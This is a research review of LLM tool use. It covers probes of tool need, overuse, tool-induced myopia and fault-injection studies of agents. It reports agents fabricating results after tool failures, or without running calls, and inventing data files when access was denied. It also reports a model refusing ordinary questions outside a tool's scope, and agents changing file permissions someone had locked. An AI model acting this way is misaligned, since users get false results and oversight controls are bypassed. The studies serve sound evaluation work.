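Sun, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Agents Already Know When to Call Tools*, built a probe for tool need. Their benchmark, When2Tool, has 18 environments covering calculation, factual knowledge and step-by-step procedures, each with easy, medium and hard tasks. The main experiment used 15 of them:

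1. They ran each model on 900 tasks without tools and labelled a task as needing a tool if the model failed it.
2. They recorded the hidden state at the last token of the prompt, before the model had written anything.
3. They trained the probe to predict the label and tested it on 2,250 new tasks.

Given one task that needed a tool and one that didn't, the probe ranked them correctly 89–96% of the time, depending on the model, compared with 50% for guessing. Yet with no instruction about when to use its tools, Llama-3.3-70B made 1,482 calls on 750 easy tasks, although it can solve about three-quarters of such tasks without tools. The smallest model, Qwen3-1.7B, made 864 calls, but many of them were reasonable because it can solve only 37% of the easy tasks without tools.

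Prompting models to be more selective about tool use lowered their accuracy. When the prompt described tools as expensive, Qwen3-14B made about half as many calls and its accuracy fell by 16 points, because it also skipped calls that it needed. Asking Llama-3.1-8B to reason about whether it needed a tool cut its accuracy from 79.5% to 31.2%. The model wrote about calling a tool but never produced a valid call.

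Sun and colleagues got better results by using the probe's output to choose an opening sentence for the model's reply, such as "I can solve this directly without using a tool". The model then continued from there. On average across six models, tool calls fell by 38% and accuracy fell by 1.7 points. The change in accuracy ranged from a loss of 9.8 points for Llama-3.1-8B to a gain of 5.2 for Llama-3.3-70B.

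Sun and colleagues conclude that models already know when they need a tool, but this goes further than their evidence. Many of the hard tasks involve trillion-scale numbers or invented places, and the probe may be detecting these surface features. They trained a second probe only to tell easy tasks from hard ones. At a similar number of tool calls, accuracy was 82.2% with this probe and 84.8% with the original. They acknowledge that this doesn't rule out surface cues. The original probe still ranked tasks well within each of the three difficulty levels, so it must detect more than the level itself. When they applied it to six ordinary question-answering benchmarks without retraining, its rate of correct rankings fell to between 68% and 80%.

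*Model-Adaptive Tool Necessity Reveals the Knowing-Doing Gap in LLM Tool Use* (Cheng, Fan and colleagues, 2026) used a stricter label, counting a model as able to do without the tool only if it answered correctly in all ten tool-free attempts. The paper reports how often each model called a tool when it needed one and when it didn't.

| Model | Arithmetic, needed | Arithmetic, not needed | Facts, needed | Facts, not needed |
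| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen3-8B | 76% | 45% | 32% | 18% |
| Qwen3-4B | 30% | 15% | 40% | 34% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 26% | 14% | 43% | 21% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 25% | 31% | 26% | 17% |

Most of these models call a tool more often when they need one, so their behaviour partly reflects their ability. Llama-3.2-3B does the opposite on arithmetic. Both Llama models and Qwen3-4B failed to call a needed calculator more often than they called one unnecessarily, so tool overuse isn't universal.

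Cheng and colleagues trained one probe to predict whether a model needed a tool and another to predict whether it would call one. In the last layers, which determine the next token, the two probes' weights were nearly orthogonal. In most cases where the model's behaviour did not match its need, the first probe had predicted the need correctly. This supports the idea that models fail to act on information they have, though the support is weaker for factual questions, where the need probes were less accurate.

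A probe can also pick up information that the model never uses. Changing the hidden state and watching the behaviour is a stronger test. Chen, Siu and colleagues (2026) did this with five open models in *Controlling Tool Use with Heading-Specific Activation Steering*. They computed the average difference between the hidden states at the start of a reasoning step and at the start of a tool call, then added it to the hidden state whenever a model was about to start a new step.

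On the MATH problems from *SMART*, Llama-3.1-8B's tool calls fell from 1.93 to 0.35 per question, while its accuracy fell only from 51.0% to 48.3%. The model could evidently do most of the work it had been giving to tools. On questions that require up-to-date facts, its accuracy fell 11 points even though its calls fell only from 2.05 to 1.50.

Mistral-Small, with 24 billion parameters, fell further on the maths, from 76.0% to 65.4%. But Qian and colleagues measured 72.3% for the same model with no tools, so much of that drop probably comes from the intervention rather than a lack of skill.

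### Answers that vanish when a tool appears

An available tool can also stop a model from answering, even if the model never calls it. Paturi, Kenzhebayev and colleagues tested this in *When Tools Get in the Way* (September 2026), using ten subject areas with one tool each. For each area, they wrote 50 questions that the tool could answer and 50 on the same subject that it couldn't. The weather tool, for example, looks up current conditions in a city, so it can't answer a question about which layer of the atmosphere contains most weather.

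Six models answered the second set of questions first without the tool, getting 98.2% right, and then with it available, getting 63.5% right.

| Model | No tool | Tool available | Questions with a call | Tool available, with added instruction |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 99.4 | 23.4 | 7.8% | 64.4 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 99.6 | 59.4 | 19.4% | 93.8 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 99.8 | 65.6 | 26.0% | 93.4 |
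| GPT-OSS 20B | 95.8 | 94.6 | 2.4% | 95.2 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 99.6 | 100.0 | 16.0% | 97.6 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 94.8 | 38.0 | 76.0% | 83.6 |

Flash-Lite lost 76 points while calling the tool on fewer than 8% of the questions. It correctly identified an anemometer without the tool, but when the weather tool was available, it replied that it could only provide weather information. It had apparently treated the tool's scope as the limit of what it was allowed to discuss. It would have scored excellently on a test that only checks whether a model avoids calling an irrelevant tool.

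Llama 3.3 called the tool on three-quarters of the questions, so needless calls probably explain many of its wrong answers. Grok made more calls than Flash-Lite but still answered every question correctly. All six models date from 2025 or earlier. Two of them were unaffected, which shows that offering a model a tool doesn't always cause the problem.

The losses were largest where the tool's function was closest to the question. In mathematics, where the tool computes definite integrals and the questions ask for indefinite ones, the median model got only 37% right. When the conversation already included a successful tool call, the models recovered 410 of the 1,056 answers they had lost when the tool appeared, but they also lost 232 that had survived. Paturi and colleagues asked each question only once per condition, so some of these changes may be due to chance.

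To restore the answers, the researchers added a four-sentence instruction to the prompt (the paper describes it as a single sentence). It told the model that tools are optional and don't limit its general knowledge, and that it should answer directly when a tool doesn't suit the question. The average score rose to 88.0%, recovering about 70% of the loss.

On questions that did need the tool, the effect of the instruction varied by model. GPT-OSS made fewer of the calls it needed, and its score fell from 84.6% to 79.8%. Gemini 2.5 Pro's score fell from 95.4% to 86.8%. But Flash-Lite's rose from 78.8% to 95.8%, and Llama's from 35.0% to 87.2%. For those two models, the instruction seems to have corrected a more general failure to use tools for their intended purpose.

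Models can also drop a correct answer after a tool call. *Can Small Agents Collaborate to Beat a Single Large Language Model?* (2026) describes cases where a search returned nothing and the model replaced a correct answer from memory with "insufficient information".

### Tool-induced myopia

The tests so far measure only whether the model gets the answer. In *From Proof to Program*, Fatahi Bayat, Pezeshkpour and Hruschka (2025) asked whether a tool also changes how a model reaches a correct answer. They call it tool-induced myopia when a model narrows its reasoning to what the tool can compute, for example by trying many numbers when the problem calls for a proof. Running code for an exact calculation doesn't count as myopia if the model also supplies the necessary argument.

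They collected 1,679 competition problems for which, in GPT-5's judgement, Python is useful but not sufficient, and used 1,000 of them as a test. Seven commercial models solved these problems with and without a code interpreter. Apart from final answers, there were three measures of reasoning, all taken only on problems with correct final answers:

- **Win rate.** GPT-5 compared the two solutions in random order. It scored each one for errors of logic, unsupported assumptions, poor strategy and faulty algebra or arithmetic, and the solution with the lower average won.
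- **Miss rate.** GPT-5 counted the share of steps in a reference solution that were absent from the model's solution.
- **Step accuracy.** A separate model, trained on about 800,000 labelled steps of mathematics, judged whether each step was sound.

| Model | Right answers, alone | Right answers, with code | Win rate, with code | Missed steps, alone | Missed steps, with code |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
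| GPT-4.1-mini | 30.0 | 28.7 | 41.4 | 45.7 | 49.9 |
| GPT-4.1 | 24.6 | 27.0 | 45.6 | 48.1 | 49.9 |
| o4-mini | 45.1 | 64.4 | 50.9 | 45.5 | 47.6 |
| GPT-5 | 67.5 | 71.9 | 44.0 | 38.8 | 43.8 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 24.3 | 25.1 | 47.3 | 54.2 | 56.6 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 45.4 | 45.7 | 45.4 | 40.2 | 40.9 |
| Claude Opus 4 | 28.0 | 40.5 | 58.6 | 50.9 | 52.8 |
| Average | 37.8 | 43.3 | 47.6 | 46.2 | 48.8 |

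The paper's summary reports that using code improves final answers by up to 19.3 points but makes reasoning consistently worse. However, the two models that gained most were the two whose reasoning GPT-5 preferred when they used code. o4-mini gained 19.3 points, and GPT-5 narrowly preferred its solutions with code. Claude Opus 4 had the next largest gain, and GPT-5 clearly preferred its solutions with code. GPT-4.1-mini's solutions with code lost by the widest margin, and that model also got slightly fewer answers right with code.

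The other measures point more consistently towards worse reasoning. Every model missed more steps with code, although the average increase was only 2.6 percentage points, or about a quarter of a step in a ten-step solution. Step accuracy fell from 76.7% to 71.1% on average and rose only for Gemini 2.0 Flash.

With code, the models made fewer mistakes in algebra and arithmetic, but nearly all of them made more errors of logic, assumption and strategy. The share of solutions with no errors also fell. For most models, the more tool calls a solution used, the worse it compared with the tool-free solution to the same problem. This fits the idea that heavy tool use displaces reasoning, but models may also make more calls on problems that suit them badly.

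Two of the authors then read 70 solutions, ten per model, that the measures had flagged as most suspect. They found myopia in 38 of them (54.3%). Because they chose the most suspect solutions, this figure doesn't estimate how common myopia is.

### Is judged reasoning a fair measure?

In one published example, the task is to find every set of six consecutive positive integers that can be split into three pairs so that two of the pairs' products add up to the third. Gemini 2.5 Flash wrote a script that tried all pairings up to some limit. The script found the three correct sets, which start at 1, 2 and 6, and the model concluded that the search "strongly suggests" there are no others.

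The search leaves a gap because it can't rule out solutions beyond its limit, but a short argument closes it. If the first number is n, the smallest possible sum of two products is 2n² + 6n + 2, and the largest single product is n² + 9n + 20. The sum is larger than the product for every n above 6, so there are no solutions in that range. A computer check of the first six cases completes the proof. The solution lacked a bound on the search, but using code for the rest was fine.

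The measures should distinguish these two situations, but they do so only partly. The miss rate compares a solution with a reference derivation, so it penalizes a valid search for omitting steps that the search made unnecessary. Fatahi Bayat and colleagues acknowledge that it can be too harsh on valid alternatives. The step judge is a doubtful guide to reasoning quality, because it scores GPT-4.1-mini higher than GPT-5 even though GPT-5 solves more than twice as many of the problems. The win rate gives limited credit to a tool that removes arithmetic errors, because arithmetic is only one of its four categories. GPT-5 also judges its own solutions.

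How much the missing argument matters depends on what the solution is for. A student or a mathematician needs the proof, but an engineer who wants a number may be better off with o4-mini's extra 19 points. Even then, relying on an unproved search limit is risky, because it will sometimes produce a wrong answer that looks just as well supported.

Fatahi Bayat and colleagues tried two remedies on GPT-4.1. In the simpler one, they added a sentence instructing the model to treat code and its results only as helpful hints. GPT-5 chose the solutions written with this instruction over the original ones 52.7% of the time, where 50% would mean no change, but the share of correct answers fell from 27.0% to 25.1%.

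The other remedy was direct preference optimization. The preferred solutions came from GPT-4.1 with the added sentence. To make the rejected ones, GPT-4.1 rewrote part of each solution to rely on code output instead of argument. The results stayed the same, so training on these pairs could reward only the manner of reasoning, not correctness. The trained model won 58.2% of comparisons with the original, and its missed steps fell from 49.9% to 46.6%, below the 48.1% that GPT-4.1 missed with no tool. It answered 27.6% of problems correctly, too close to the original's 27.0% to count as an improvement, and its step accuracy fell from 85.9% to 83.3%. The remedy was therefore only partial, even by the paper's own measures.

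### What a test with tools on can miss

Flash-Lite's answers came back when the tool was removed, and also when an instruction explained what the tool was for. Editing a prompt doesn't restore erased knowledge, so the model must still have had it. Llama-3.1-8B likewise still solved most of the same maths problems after Chen and colleagues suppressed its tool calls. Both models had these abilities in their weights, but offering a tool kept them from using them.

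The same methods can't detect abilities that tool training erased. The overuse rate counts only questions that a model answers correctly without tools, so a model that had lost all ability to do arithmetic would have an overuse rate of zero. None of these tests included a matched control, either. Llama-3.1-8B solves 82% of GSM8K without tools, but nobody knows what it would have scored if its developers had not trained it to use them.

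An evaluation that always leaves the tools on can underestimate or overestimate what a model can do without them. It would put Flash-Lite's knowledge at 23% on a set of questions when the model can answer 99% of them. It would also score o4-mini at 64% on competition problems, although the model solves only 45% of them without the interpreter, and so would hide how much a user would lose in an outage.

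Running every question twice, with and without tools, avoids both errors but takes roughly twice the compute. *PRIOR* (2026) does this for visual models with zoom and code tools, scoring each trained model on the same 6,431 questions, once with the tools available and once with their schemas removed. Paturi and colleagues recommend this kind of tool-free control for any evaluation of a model with tools.

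## Fault tests: tools that are missing or report an error

A model that answers well without tools may still do badly when a tool fails partway through a task. Researchers study this with fault injection. They deliberately break one of the tools that an agent (a model working through a series of tool calls) uses for a task, then compare the outcome with a run of the same task in which all the tools work. An open fault produces an error message or a timeout, while in a silent fault the tool returns wrong output without warning.

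### Comparing broken runs with clean ones

Gurram (2026), in *Measuring What Tool-Using LLM Agents Actually Do*, ran seven models on the same tasks twice, using simulated calendar, weather and medical tools. In one run of each pair, a program changed one argument of the first tool call before executing it, for example by asking for the weather in Manchester instead of London. The effect of the fault is

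effect = P(wrong | fault) − P(wrong | clean)

Over 1,085 pairs, the share of wrong answers rose 22 points, from 52.4% in clean runs to 74.5% in runs with the fault. In 286 pairs only the run with the fault went wrong, and in 47 only the clean run did, which shows that results vary from run to run. Of the 516 pairs with a correct clean run, 55% failed after the fault, but some of those would have failed on a second clean run too.

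A fault test is also informative only if the agent encounters the fault. Gemini 2.0 Flash got 94.9% of its clean runs and 95.4% of its faulted runs wrong. The rates are this close only because it executed no tool in 165 of its 175 faulted runs.

The measured effect also depends on how the answers are scored. When three language models judged the same pairs, it was 2.5 points instead of 22. The models had only a description of each task to compare the answers with, so they couldn't check whether a reported temperature was correct.

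### Taking the tool away

The simplest fault is to remove the tool. Koplow, Galanti and Poggio (2026), in *Tool Use Reduces Depth-Induced Collapse in OOD Reasoning*, did this partway through a long logic problem. A hidden formula consists of many terms, each with its own switch and three of 12 yes/no variables. A term is on when its switch and all three variables are on, and the formula outputs 1 when an odd number of terms are on. The model sees the terms found so far and 32 examples, and has to name the three variables in the next term:

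1. For each example, it works out which of the known terms are on.
2. It cancels their effect on the output. What remains is 1 if the unknown term is on and 0 if it is off.
3. It looks for the three variables that are on in every example where a 1 remains.

A guess has a 1 in 220 chance (0.45%) of being right. The procedure is simple but long. Half of the known switches are on in a typical example, so across the 32 examples the model has to evaluate about 500 terms when 31 are known and about 4,000 when 255 are known. A short program can do this easily.

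Koplow and colleagues let two Qwen3 reasoning models, with 4 and 30 billion parameters, write and run such a program. After a successful step with 31 known terms, they told each model that it could no longer run code and gave it the next step. The working program stayed in the context, and the model could revise its answer three times. Accuracy was between 0% and 0.4%, no better than guessing.

This result is evidence of inability rather than dependence on the tool. The same models also score close to chance at this depth if they never have the tool, so the ability had only ever come from the interpreter.

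Stronger models have the same trouble at greater depth. Without tools, OpenAI's Sol 5.6 solved all ten problems with 15 known terms and Anthropic's Opus 4.8 solved six, but each solved only 3 of 100 problems with 127 known terms. With code, Sol 5.6 solved all 50 problems at that depth and Opus 4.8 solved 49.

Koplow and colleagues disabled execution only for the two small models, at a depth that neither can manage unaided. A proper test of dependence would remove the interpreter from Sol at 15 terms, where it succeeds without one, so that any drop in its score would have to come from the removal.

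### The same removal in two frameworks

Removing a tool can also help. Zhou, Li and colleagues (*AlphaDiana*, 2026) tested models inside different agent frameworks, the software that prompts a model, runs its tool calls and returns the results. They deleted the tool descriptions and related instructions from two frameworks, ZeroClaw and OpenCode. They ran Qwen3.5-27B and Kimi-K2.6 in both frameworks on GPQA-Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, and on the 2026 AIME mathematics competition.

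Average accuracy fell in three of the four ZeroClaw comparisons and rose in three of the four OpenCode comparisons. Both frameworks used the same two models, so a lack of ability in the weights can't explain the difference.

Kimi in OpenCode attempted each of 30 AIME problems four times with tools and four times without. With tools, 104 of its 120 attempts were correct, and it solved every problem at least once. Without tools, 116 attempts were correct. It solved 29 problems on every attempt and never solved the other. The 12 additional correct attempts suggest that the tools interfered with work it could do alone, but a difference of one problem is too small to show that they let it solve problems it otherwise couldn't.

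The tools may not have caused all of this, because Zhou and colleagues removed instructions along with them. A shorter prompt could have helped by itself, much as Paturi and colleagues' models recovered answers when a tool description was removed. When Zhou and colleagues also tested the models with no framework or tools, Qwen answered 159 of 198 GPQA questions correctly. Each framework lost 18 to 36 of those correct answers and gained 8 to 13 others. Some of these changes must be due to chance, since each system answered each question only once.

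### When the tool reports an error

Faults that leave the tool in place are more varied. *When Tools Fail, Agents Fabricate* (Kaynar, Yan and Kingsford, 2026) tested four agents under nine kinds of fault, for a total of 2,100 faulted runs. Its 30 tasks use real files, small databases, a local web server and a command line. Each task needs a minimum of two to seven tool calls, depending on the task, and has a second route to the answer in case the first fails. Timeouts, network errors and locked databases cleared on half of the retries, and the other faults never cleared.

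A judge model compared each final answer with the known correct one. It classed the run as correct, as fabricated (stating a wrong or unsupported answer as fact) or as an honest failure, which included giving no answer.

| Fault | Fabricated | Honest failure | Correct |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Only part of the data comes back | 38% | 22% | 40% |
| Malformed output | 16% | 28% | 56% |
| Permission denied | 15% | 78% | 7% |
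| Timeout | 15% | 25% | 60% |
| Network error | 14% | 28% | 58% |
| Login required | 13% | 53% | 33% |
| Program exits with an error | 11% | 33% | 56% |
| Not found | 11% | 30% | 59% |
| Database locked | 6% | 39% | 55% |

Correct recovery ranged from 18.9% for Llama-3.1-8B to 67.6% for DeepSeek-V4. Llama also fabricated most often, in 25.9% of runs, and DeepSeek least often, in 5.5%. Claude Haiku 4.5 recovered nearly as often as DeepSeek, at 62.9%, but fabricated in 19.0% of runs. These rates aren't adjusted for each model's results in the clean runs, so some of Llama's failures are probably on tasks it can't do even with working tools.

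Partial data is by far the worst case. In one run, a tool returned half of the rows in a file, and the agent reported total revenue of 32,000 when the true figure was 48,750. This is fabrication only in a loose sense, because the agent correctly added real rows and had no warning that others were missing. Malformed output also comes without an error message. For the seven open faults, fabrication ranged from 6% to 15%.

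The 38% probably underestimates the risk from partial data. In 84 of the 307 runs where this fault fired, it changed nothing, for example because the result already had only one row.

Kaynar and colleagues broke the same call in three ways to check that the returned content was responsible for the fabrication. The agents fabricated in 35.2% of runs when the call returned misleading partial data, 19.8% when it returned nothing and 16.0% when it returned a refusal. DeepSeek's rate fell from 25% with partial data to zero with a refusal, but Llama-3.1-8B's fell only from 37% to 33%, so a clear error message evidently doesn't help every model.

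In Kaynar and colleagues' analysis, the kind of fault accounts for 6.1% of the variation in whether a run ends in fabrication, and the model accounts for 3.8%. They conclude that the kind of fault matters more than the model. Most of the variation has other sources, though, and the nearly fivefold difference between the best and worst models shows that the choice of model also matters considerably.

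Agents that repeated a visibly failing call three or more times fabricated in 7.0% of runs, compared with 20.7% for those that repeated it at most once. This does not necessarily mean that persistent agents are more honest, because the low-retry group includes runs with partial data, where the agent saw no error to react to. When the tool denied access outright, fabrication stayed between 11% and 15% however often the agent retried.

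The fabrication rate rose from 17.3% to 25.6% when agents didn't reason before each action, with no change in correct answers. Adding an instruction to report missing data and never invent a value lowered the rate to 13.7%. The instruction cut fabrication after permission denials from 15% to 6% but had no effect when the data was partial, which makes sense because the agents didn't know that anything was missing.

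Permission denials were the hardest to work around. When Kaynar and colleagues let agents change file permissions themselves, DeepSeek's accuracy on these tasks rose from 9.7% to 81.9%. It is doubtful whether users should welcome this, because someone may have locked the file deliberately. In that case, it would have been better for the agent to report that it could not complete the task.

### Results from calls that never ran

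Gurram found that agents can also fabricate results when no tool has failed. Agents reported a tool's result without having executed any call in 0% (GPT-4o and Qwen2.5-7B) to 42.5% (Hermes-3-Llama-3.1-8B) of the runs with a changed argument. These are low estimates, because the detection rule misses about a third of the cases that a judge model finds.

The framework caused much of the problem. The commercial models executed no call in 469 of these runs, and in 462 of them the model had written a tool call and a final answer in the same output. The framework gave priority to the final answer and ended the run before executing the call. The answer it returned was the model's prediction of the tool's result.

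Qwen2.5-14B made calls in 61% of runs in Gurram's framework but in 93.5% through a standard function-calling interface. A fabrication rate therefore depends on both the model and the software around it. Stopping the model's output after each call, so that it has to wait for the result, would probably prevent most of these cases.

### Where the error appears

Where an error appears in the conversation also affects what a model does next. *Same Error, Different Recovery* (Woo, Conde and Reviriego, 2026) tested 13 open models with 3 to 70 billion parameters on three types of error. After a temporary failure, such as an overloaded server, the model should repeat the call. If the error message identifies a faulty argument, the model should correct it, and if the service refuses access, it should stop and tell the user.

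Normally the error comes back as the tool's result. In the first set of experiments, five of the six main models retried a call that had failed temporarily at most 37% of the time when errors came back this way. When the researchers moved the error into a separate note and removed the failed call from the conversation, the same five models nearly always responded correctly to errors they could fix or retry.

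But removing the failed call made Llama models less likely to stop after unrecoverable errors. Llama-3.3-70B correctly stopped after 95% of these errors in the normal arrangement and after only 2% when a note replaced the failed call. When the failed call stayed and the same note followed as a new user message, it stopped every time.

The smaller Llama-3.1-8B never stopped correctly in 60 attempts, even when the note that replaced the failed call included "Do not call any tool again". The larger model's weights already contained the knowledge of when to give up, but the layout of the conversation determined whether the model used it. For the other models, the choice between the two kinds of note made almost no difference on average.

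The notes also included a sentence of advice, for example that a retry would probably succeed. The scores therefore measure how well a model follows advice about an error more than how well it can diagnose one. Some of that advice could be harmful outside a test. If a payment went through before the connection timed out, for example, repeating the call would charge the customer twice.

Woo and colleagues added the version that keeps the failed call to the software that runs the models. On ToolMaze, a benchmark with deliberate tool failures, success after explicit errors rose by 14.2 points for models with 7 to 8 billion parameters and by 10.5 points for those with 32 to 70 billion. The software recognised the type of error and gave the right advice in only 29.8% of these cases, so better detection might increase the gain. Results on Loud/Quiet, another benchmark of tool failures, did not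 measurably improve.

In another test, a coding agent worked on tasks that required data from a service, but the service refused access. In 12 runs without the added note, the agent reported the problem seven times and wrote a file of invented results five times. With the note, it reported the problem in all 12 runs and never wrote a file. The sample was small, with six tasks and two models, but inventing data is a serious failure, and a short note was enough to prevent it here.

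### Training agents to recover

Models may fail these tests because they were trained with tools that always worked, so they never learned what to do when one breaks. *PALADIN* (Vuddanti, Chittiprolu and colleagues, 2025) trained models on more than 50,000 records of tool use, about 80% of which contained a failure and an attempt to recover.

To make these records, they took tasks from ToolBench, an existing collection, inserted an error into a run and cut the run off at that point. GPT-5 then wrote a continuation in which the agent diagnoses the error and responds to it. The training loss gives extra weight to these passages:

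L = L_all + λ · L_recovery

L_all is the ordinary loss on the agent's successful runs, L_recovery is the same loss computed only on the words that follow a "Recovery" label, and λ sets how much extra weight those words get.

When a call fails, the trained agent also gets help from a program that finds the most similar case in a list of about 55 known failures and supplies the matching response. With this help, the trained Gemma-3 12B recovered from nearly 90% of failures (89.86% in the paper's abstract and 89.68% in its results table), up from 23.75%. Without the list, the trained model recovered from 61.4% of failures.

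| Model | Original | Trained, no list | Trained, with list | Critic, with list of fixes |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gemma-3 12B | 23.8% | 61.4% | 89.7% | 76.3% |
| Qwen-2.5 14B | 37.7% | 73.3% | 94.7% | 81.7% |
| AM-Thinking V1 | 49.9% | 81.2% | 96.1% | 89.9% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 21.8% | 48.6% | 79.8% | 63.4% |

The last column shows a comparison system that apparently had no recovery training. A second model checked each call for errors, and the agent could choose from a list of suitable fixes 70% of the time. With all four models, this system worked better than PALADIN did with its training but without its list. Much of PALADIN's skill in handling broken tools thus depends on looking up what to do, which is a form of offloading.

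The high scores also come from favourable conditions. GPT-5 wrote the training examples, simulated the tools and graded the results, following guidelines that specified the expected responses. An agent that had learned GPT-5's preferred way of handling errors would do well on such a test. The simulated tools might also be easier to work with than real ones. In one published example, the advice is to synchronise the system clock, and a simulated function reports that this is done.

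*BENCH2ROBUST* (Chen, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) controls more carefully which response each failure requires. In some episodes the original tool works after a retry, in others the agent has to switch to an equivalent tool, and in the rest no available tool can complete the task. This prevents an agent that just keeps retrying from looking skilful because a random fault cleared. Calls to tools that aren't blocked also fail 40% of the time, within limits on the number of failures. Performance fell in 69 of the 70 combinations of seven models and ten sets of tasks, by up to 46.7 points.

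They then tried two remedies on Qwen3-4B. One adds recovery context to the prompt: a list of equivalent tools, rules for when to retry or stop, and estimates of how often agents recover from each error. The other is reinforcement learning on tasks with injected faults. The results below are for 402 customer-service tasks that the model hadn't trained on, with only the benchmark's usual tools.

| Version of Qwen3-4B | Working tools | Faulty tools |
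| --- | --- | --- |
| Original | 64.3% | 20.1% |
| With recovery context | 65.3% | 36.9% |
| After reinforcement learning | 64.5% | 26.4% |
| Both | 63.9% | 40.8% |

As with PALADIN, information supplied at the time of the failure helped more than training alone. The model kept a gain of 6.3 points with nothing extra in its prompt, and it lost no measurable accuracy on working tools. But even with training and the added information together, it recovered only about half of the accuracy it had lost to the faults. The estimates in the context also improved during the test because the benchmark showed which tasks had succeeded, and a deployed agent might not get that feedback. In a separate comparison on all the tasks, fixed estimates gave 37.8% and updated ones 41.6%, so most of the benefit didn't depend on that feedback.

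### What counts as recovery

A task can count as recovered even if the model uses no unaided ability. Vuddanti and colleagues list four responses to a failure: retry, correct the request, switch tools or stop. Answering from the model's weights isn't one of them. After a timeout, their agent should wait and try again. If a page doesn't exist, it should check the address and then try another tool. If it lacks permission, it should end the task and explain why, so an honest refusal can count as a recovery.

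Chen, Nguyen and colleagues reward the agent for completing the task, with partial credit for taking some of the required actions. They give no extra reward for stopping at the right moment, even in training episodes where no tool can work, and the scores above exclude such episodes. The researchers acknowledge that they can't tell from their results whether the model learned to admit that no answer is available.

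In most of these tests, answering from the weights would be a mistake. No model has memorised a shop's current orders or the rows of a test database, so any figure it gives without the tool is invented. But a model may be able to answer arithmetic and general knowledge questions without a tool. If a calculator times out on 36 + 59, the model should add the numbers itself. An instruction never to state a value that didn't come from a tool, like the one Kaynar and colleagues used, could discourage the model from doing this as well as from inventing figures.

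The closest existing test of whether a model can answer from its weights when a tool fails is by Kumar and colleagues, who forced models to search and returned no results. Their larger model still answered most questions from memory. An equivalent test for tools that are missing or report an error would disable a calculator on sums the model can do unaided, then count how often the model works out the answer, looks for another tool or gives up. PALADIN's recovery rate combines retries, switches and refusals in one number, so an agent that had lost the ability to add could still score well by switching to another calculator.

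## Fault tests: tools that return wrong answers without warning

When a tool returns wrong output without an error message, a model can find the mistake only by checking the output against other information it has. For example, a model must be able to multiply roughly to have grounds for questioning a calculator's wrong product, though it doesn't need that ability to detect a timeout. Silent faults can therefore test whether a model can still do a task it usually leaves to a tool.

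Sun, Min and colleagues (2024), in *Tools Fail*, give the example of 120 × 131. Most people don't know the answer but can tell roughly how large it is and that it ends in zero. It must also be a little more than 120 × 130, which is 15,600. The correct answer is 15,720, and rough checks like these expose many wrong ones:

| Calculator's result | What exposes it |
| --- | --- |
| −15,720 | Two positive numbers have a positive product |
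| 1,572 | 100 × 131 is already 13,100 |
| 15,726 | A multiple of 120 ends in zero |
| 15,820 | Only the full calculation, 15,600 + 120 |

A model that could no longer multiply might accept all four results, while one that could only estimate would reject the first three. The detection rate therefore depends on both the model's ability and how subtle the errors are.

Some silent faults don't test retained ability. For example, no model could have supplied the rows missing from Kaynar and colleagues' partial data.

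### The broken calculator

Sun and colleagues generated 300 equations such as 9 × (20 + 7), each with three whole numbers and two operations. The numbers ranged from −20 to 20 in the easy equations, −100 to 100 in the medium ones and −1,000 to 1,000 in the hard ones. The researchers gave five models each equation with a calculator result they had altered by replacing a digit, adding or removing digits, or flipping the sign. Accuracy was up to 47% lower than when the same models had no calculator. The models often copied the wrong number and made up a justification for it.

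In some runs, the prompt warned that the tool could be wrong and asked the model to verify the tool's output. In a separate test, the models only had to accept or reject 600 results, half of which were correct. The scores below are percentages from runs in which the models reasoned before answering.

| Model | Equations right, no warning | Equations right, warning | Accept/reject right, no warning | Accept/reject right, warning |
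| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-3.5 | 46 | 81 | 70 | 67 |
| GPT-4 | 86 | 89 | 96 | 97 |
| Command-R | 29 | 42 | 59 | 68 |
| Command-R+ | 60 | 84 | 73 | 78 |
| Gemini 1.5 | 93 | 95 | 95 | 96 |

The warning raised GPT-3.5's score on the equations by 35 points, so the model had been accepting the calculator's answers to many equations it could solve itself. But the two smaller models, GPT-3.5 and Command-R, also tended to reject correct results once given a reason to doubt them, so a warning can make a model reject more results without making it better at telling which ones are wrong.

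Models rejected wrong results most often on equations they could solve alone. But GPT-4, Gemini 1.5 and Command-R+ also caught the error in most of the equations they couldn't solve, which makes sense if checking takes less skill than calculating. Their checks differed somewhat from a person's, because the number of changed characters predicted rejection better than the size of the numerical error did. All five models were much less likely to reject a wrong answer when the correct one was above a million.

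### Noticing a fault during a task

These models are old, and checking one sum on request is easier than noticing a bad value in the middle of other work. Kraishan (2026), in *Loud Failures, Quiet Failures*, tested the harder case on six models from the Claude, DeepSeek and Qwen families. The agents worked through 24 simulated tasks, such as managing files, trading shares and booking travel. Each faulty run had one of four faults: a call timed out, a tool disappeared, a parameter's name changed, or a call returned a plausible wrong value, such as a number changed by 20–60% or a list with an item missing.

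Kraishan scored detection and recovery separately. For detection, a judge model read the tool call, its result and the agent's next message, and decided whether the agent had treated the result as a problem. The judge was not told whether there had been a fault. A run counted as a recovery if it left the simulated environment in the same state as a separate fault-free run by the same model.

| Fault | Treated as a problem | Same final state as a clean run |
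| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 26.8% | 63.3% |
| Timeout | 91.6% | 59.6% |
| Missing tool | 91.2% | 39.9% |
| Renamed parameter | 91.2% | 59.2% |
| Wrong value | 58.8% | 60.4% |

Agents reported a problem about equally often for each of the three open faults, but much less often for the silent one, at 58.8%. Even that figure overstates how well they detected the silent fault, because they also reported a problem in 26.8% of cases where the call had worked. The silent fault raised that rate by only 32 percentage points.

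The rates in the recovery column need a baseline because, even without faults, two runs of the same task by the same model ended in the same state only 63.3% of the time. Only the missing tool clearly lowered recovery below that rate.

The 60.4% understates the harm from the wrong values. An agent that reports a wrong bank balance to the user leaves the environment in the correct state, so the run can count as a recovery. Gurram also checked the reported values. In the pairs of runs where the altered call executed without error, the share of wrong answers rose by 44.7 points, twice the rise across all pairs. That subset is not a random sample, because it depends on what happened after the fault, but it suggests that silent faults mainly damage answers.

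Across all faults, agents recovered in 55.6% of runs when they treated the result as a problem and in 55.7% when they did not. Within the same kind of fault, noticing the problem was associated with better recovery. That association weakened once Kraishan also accounted for differences between the models, and could then have been due to chance.

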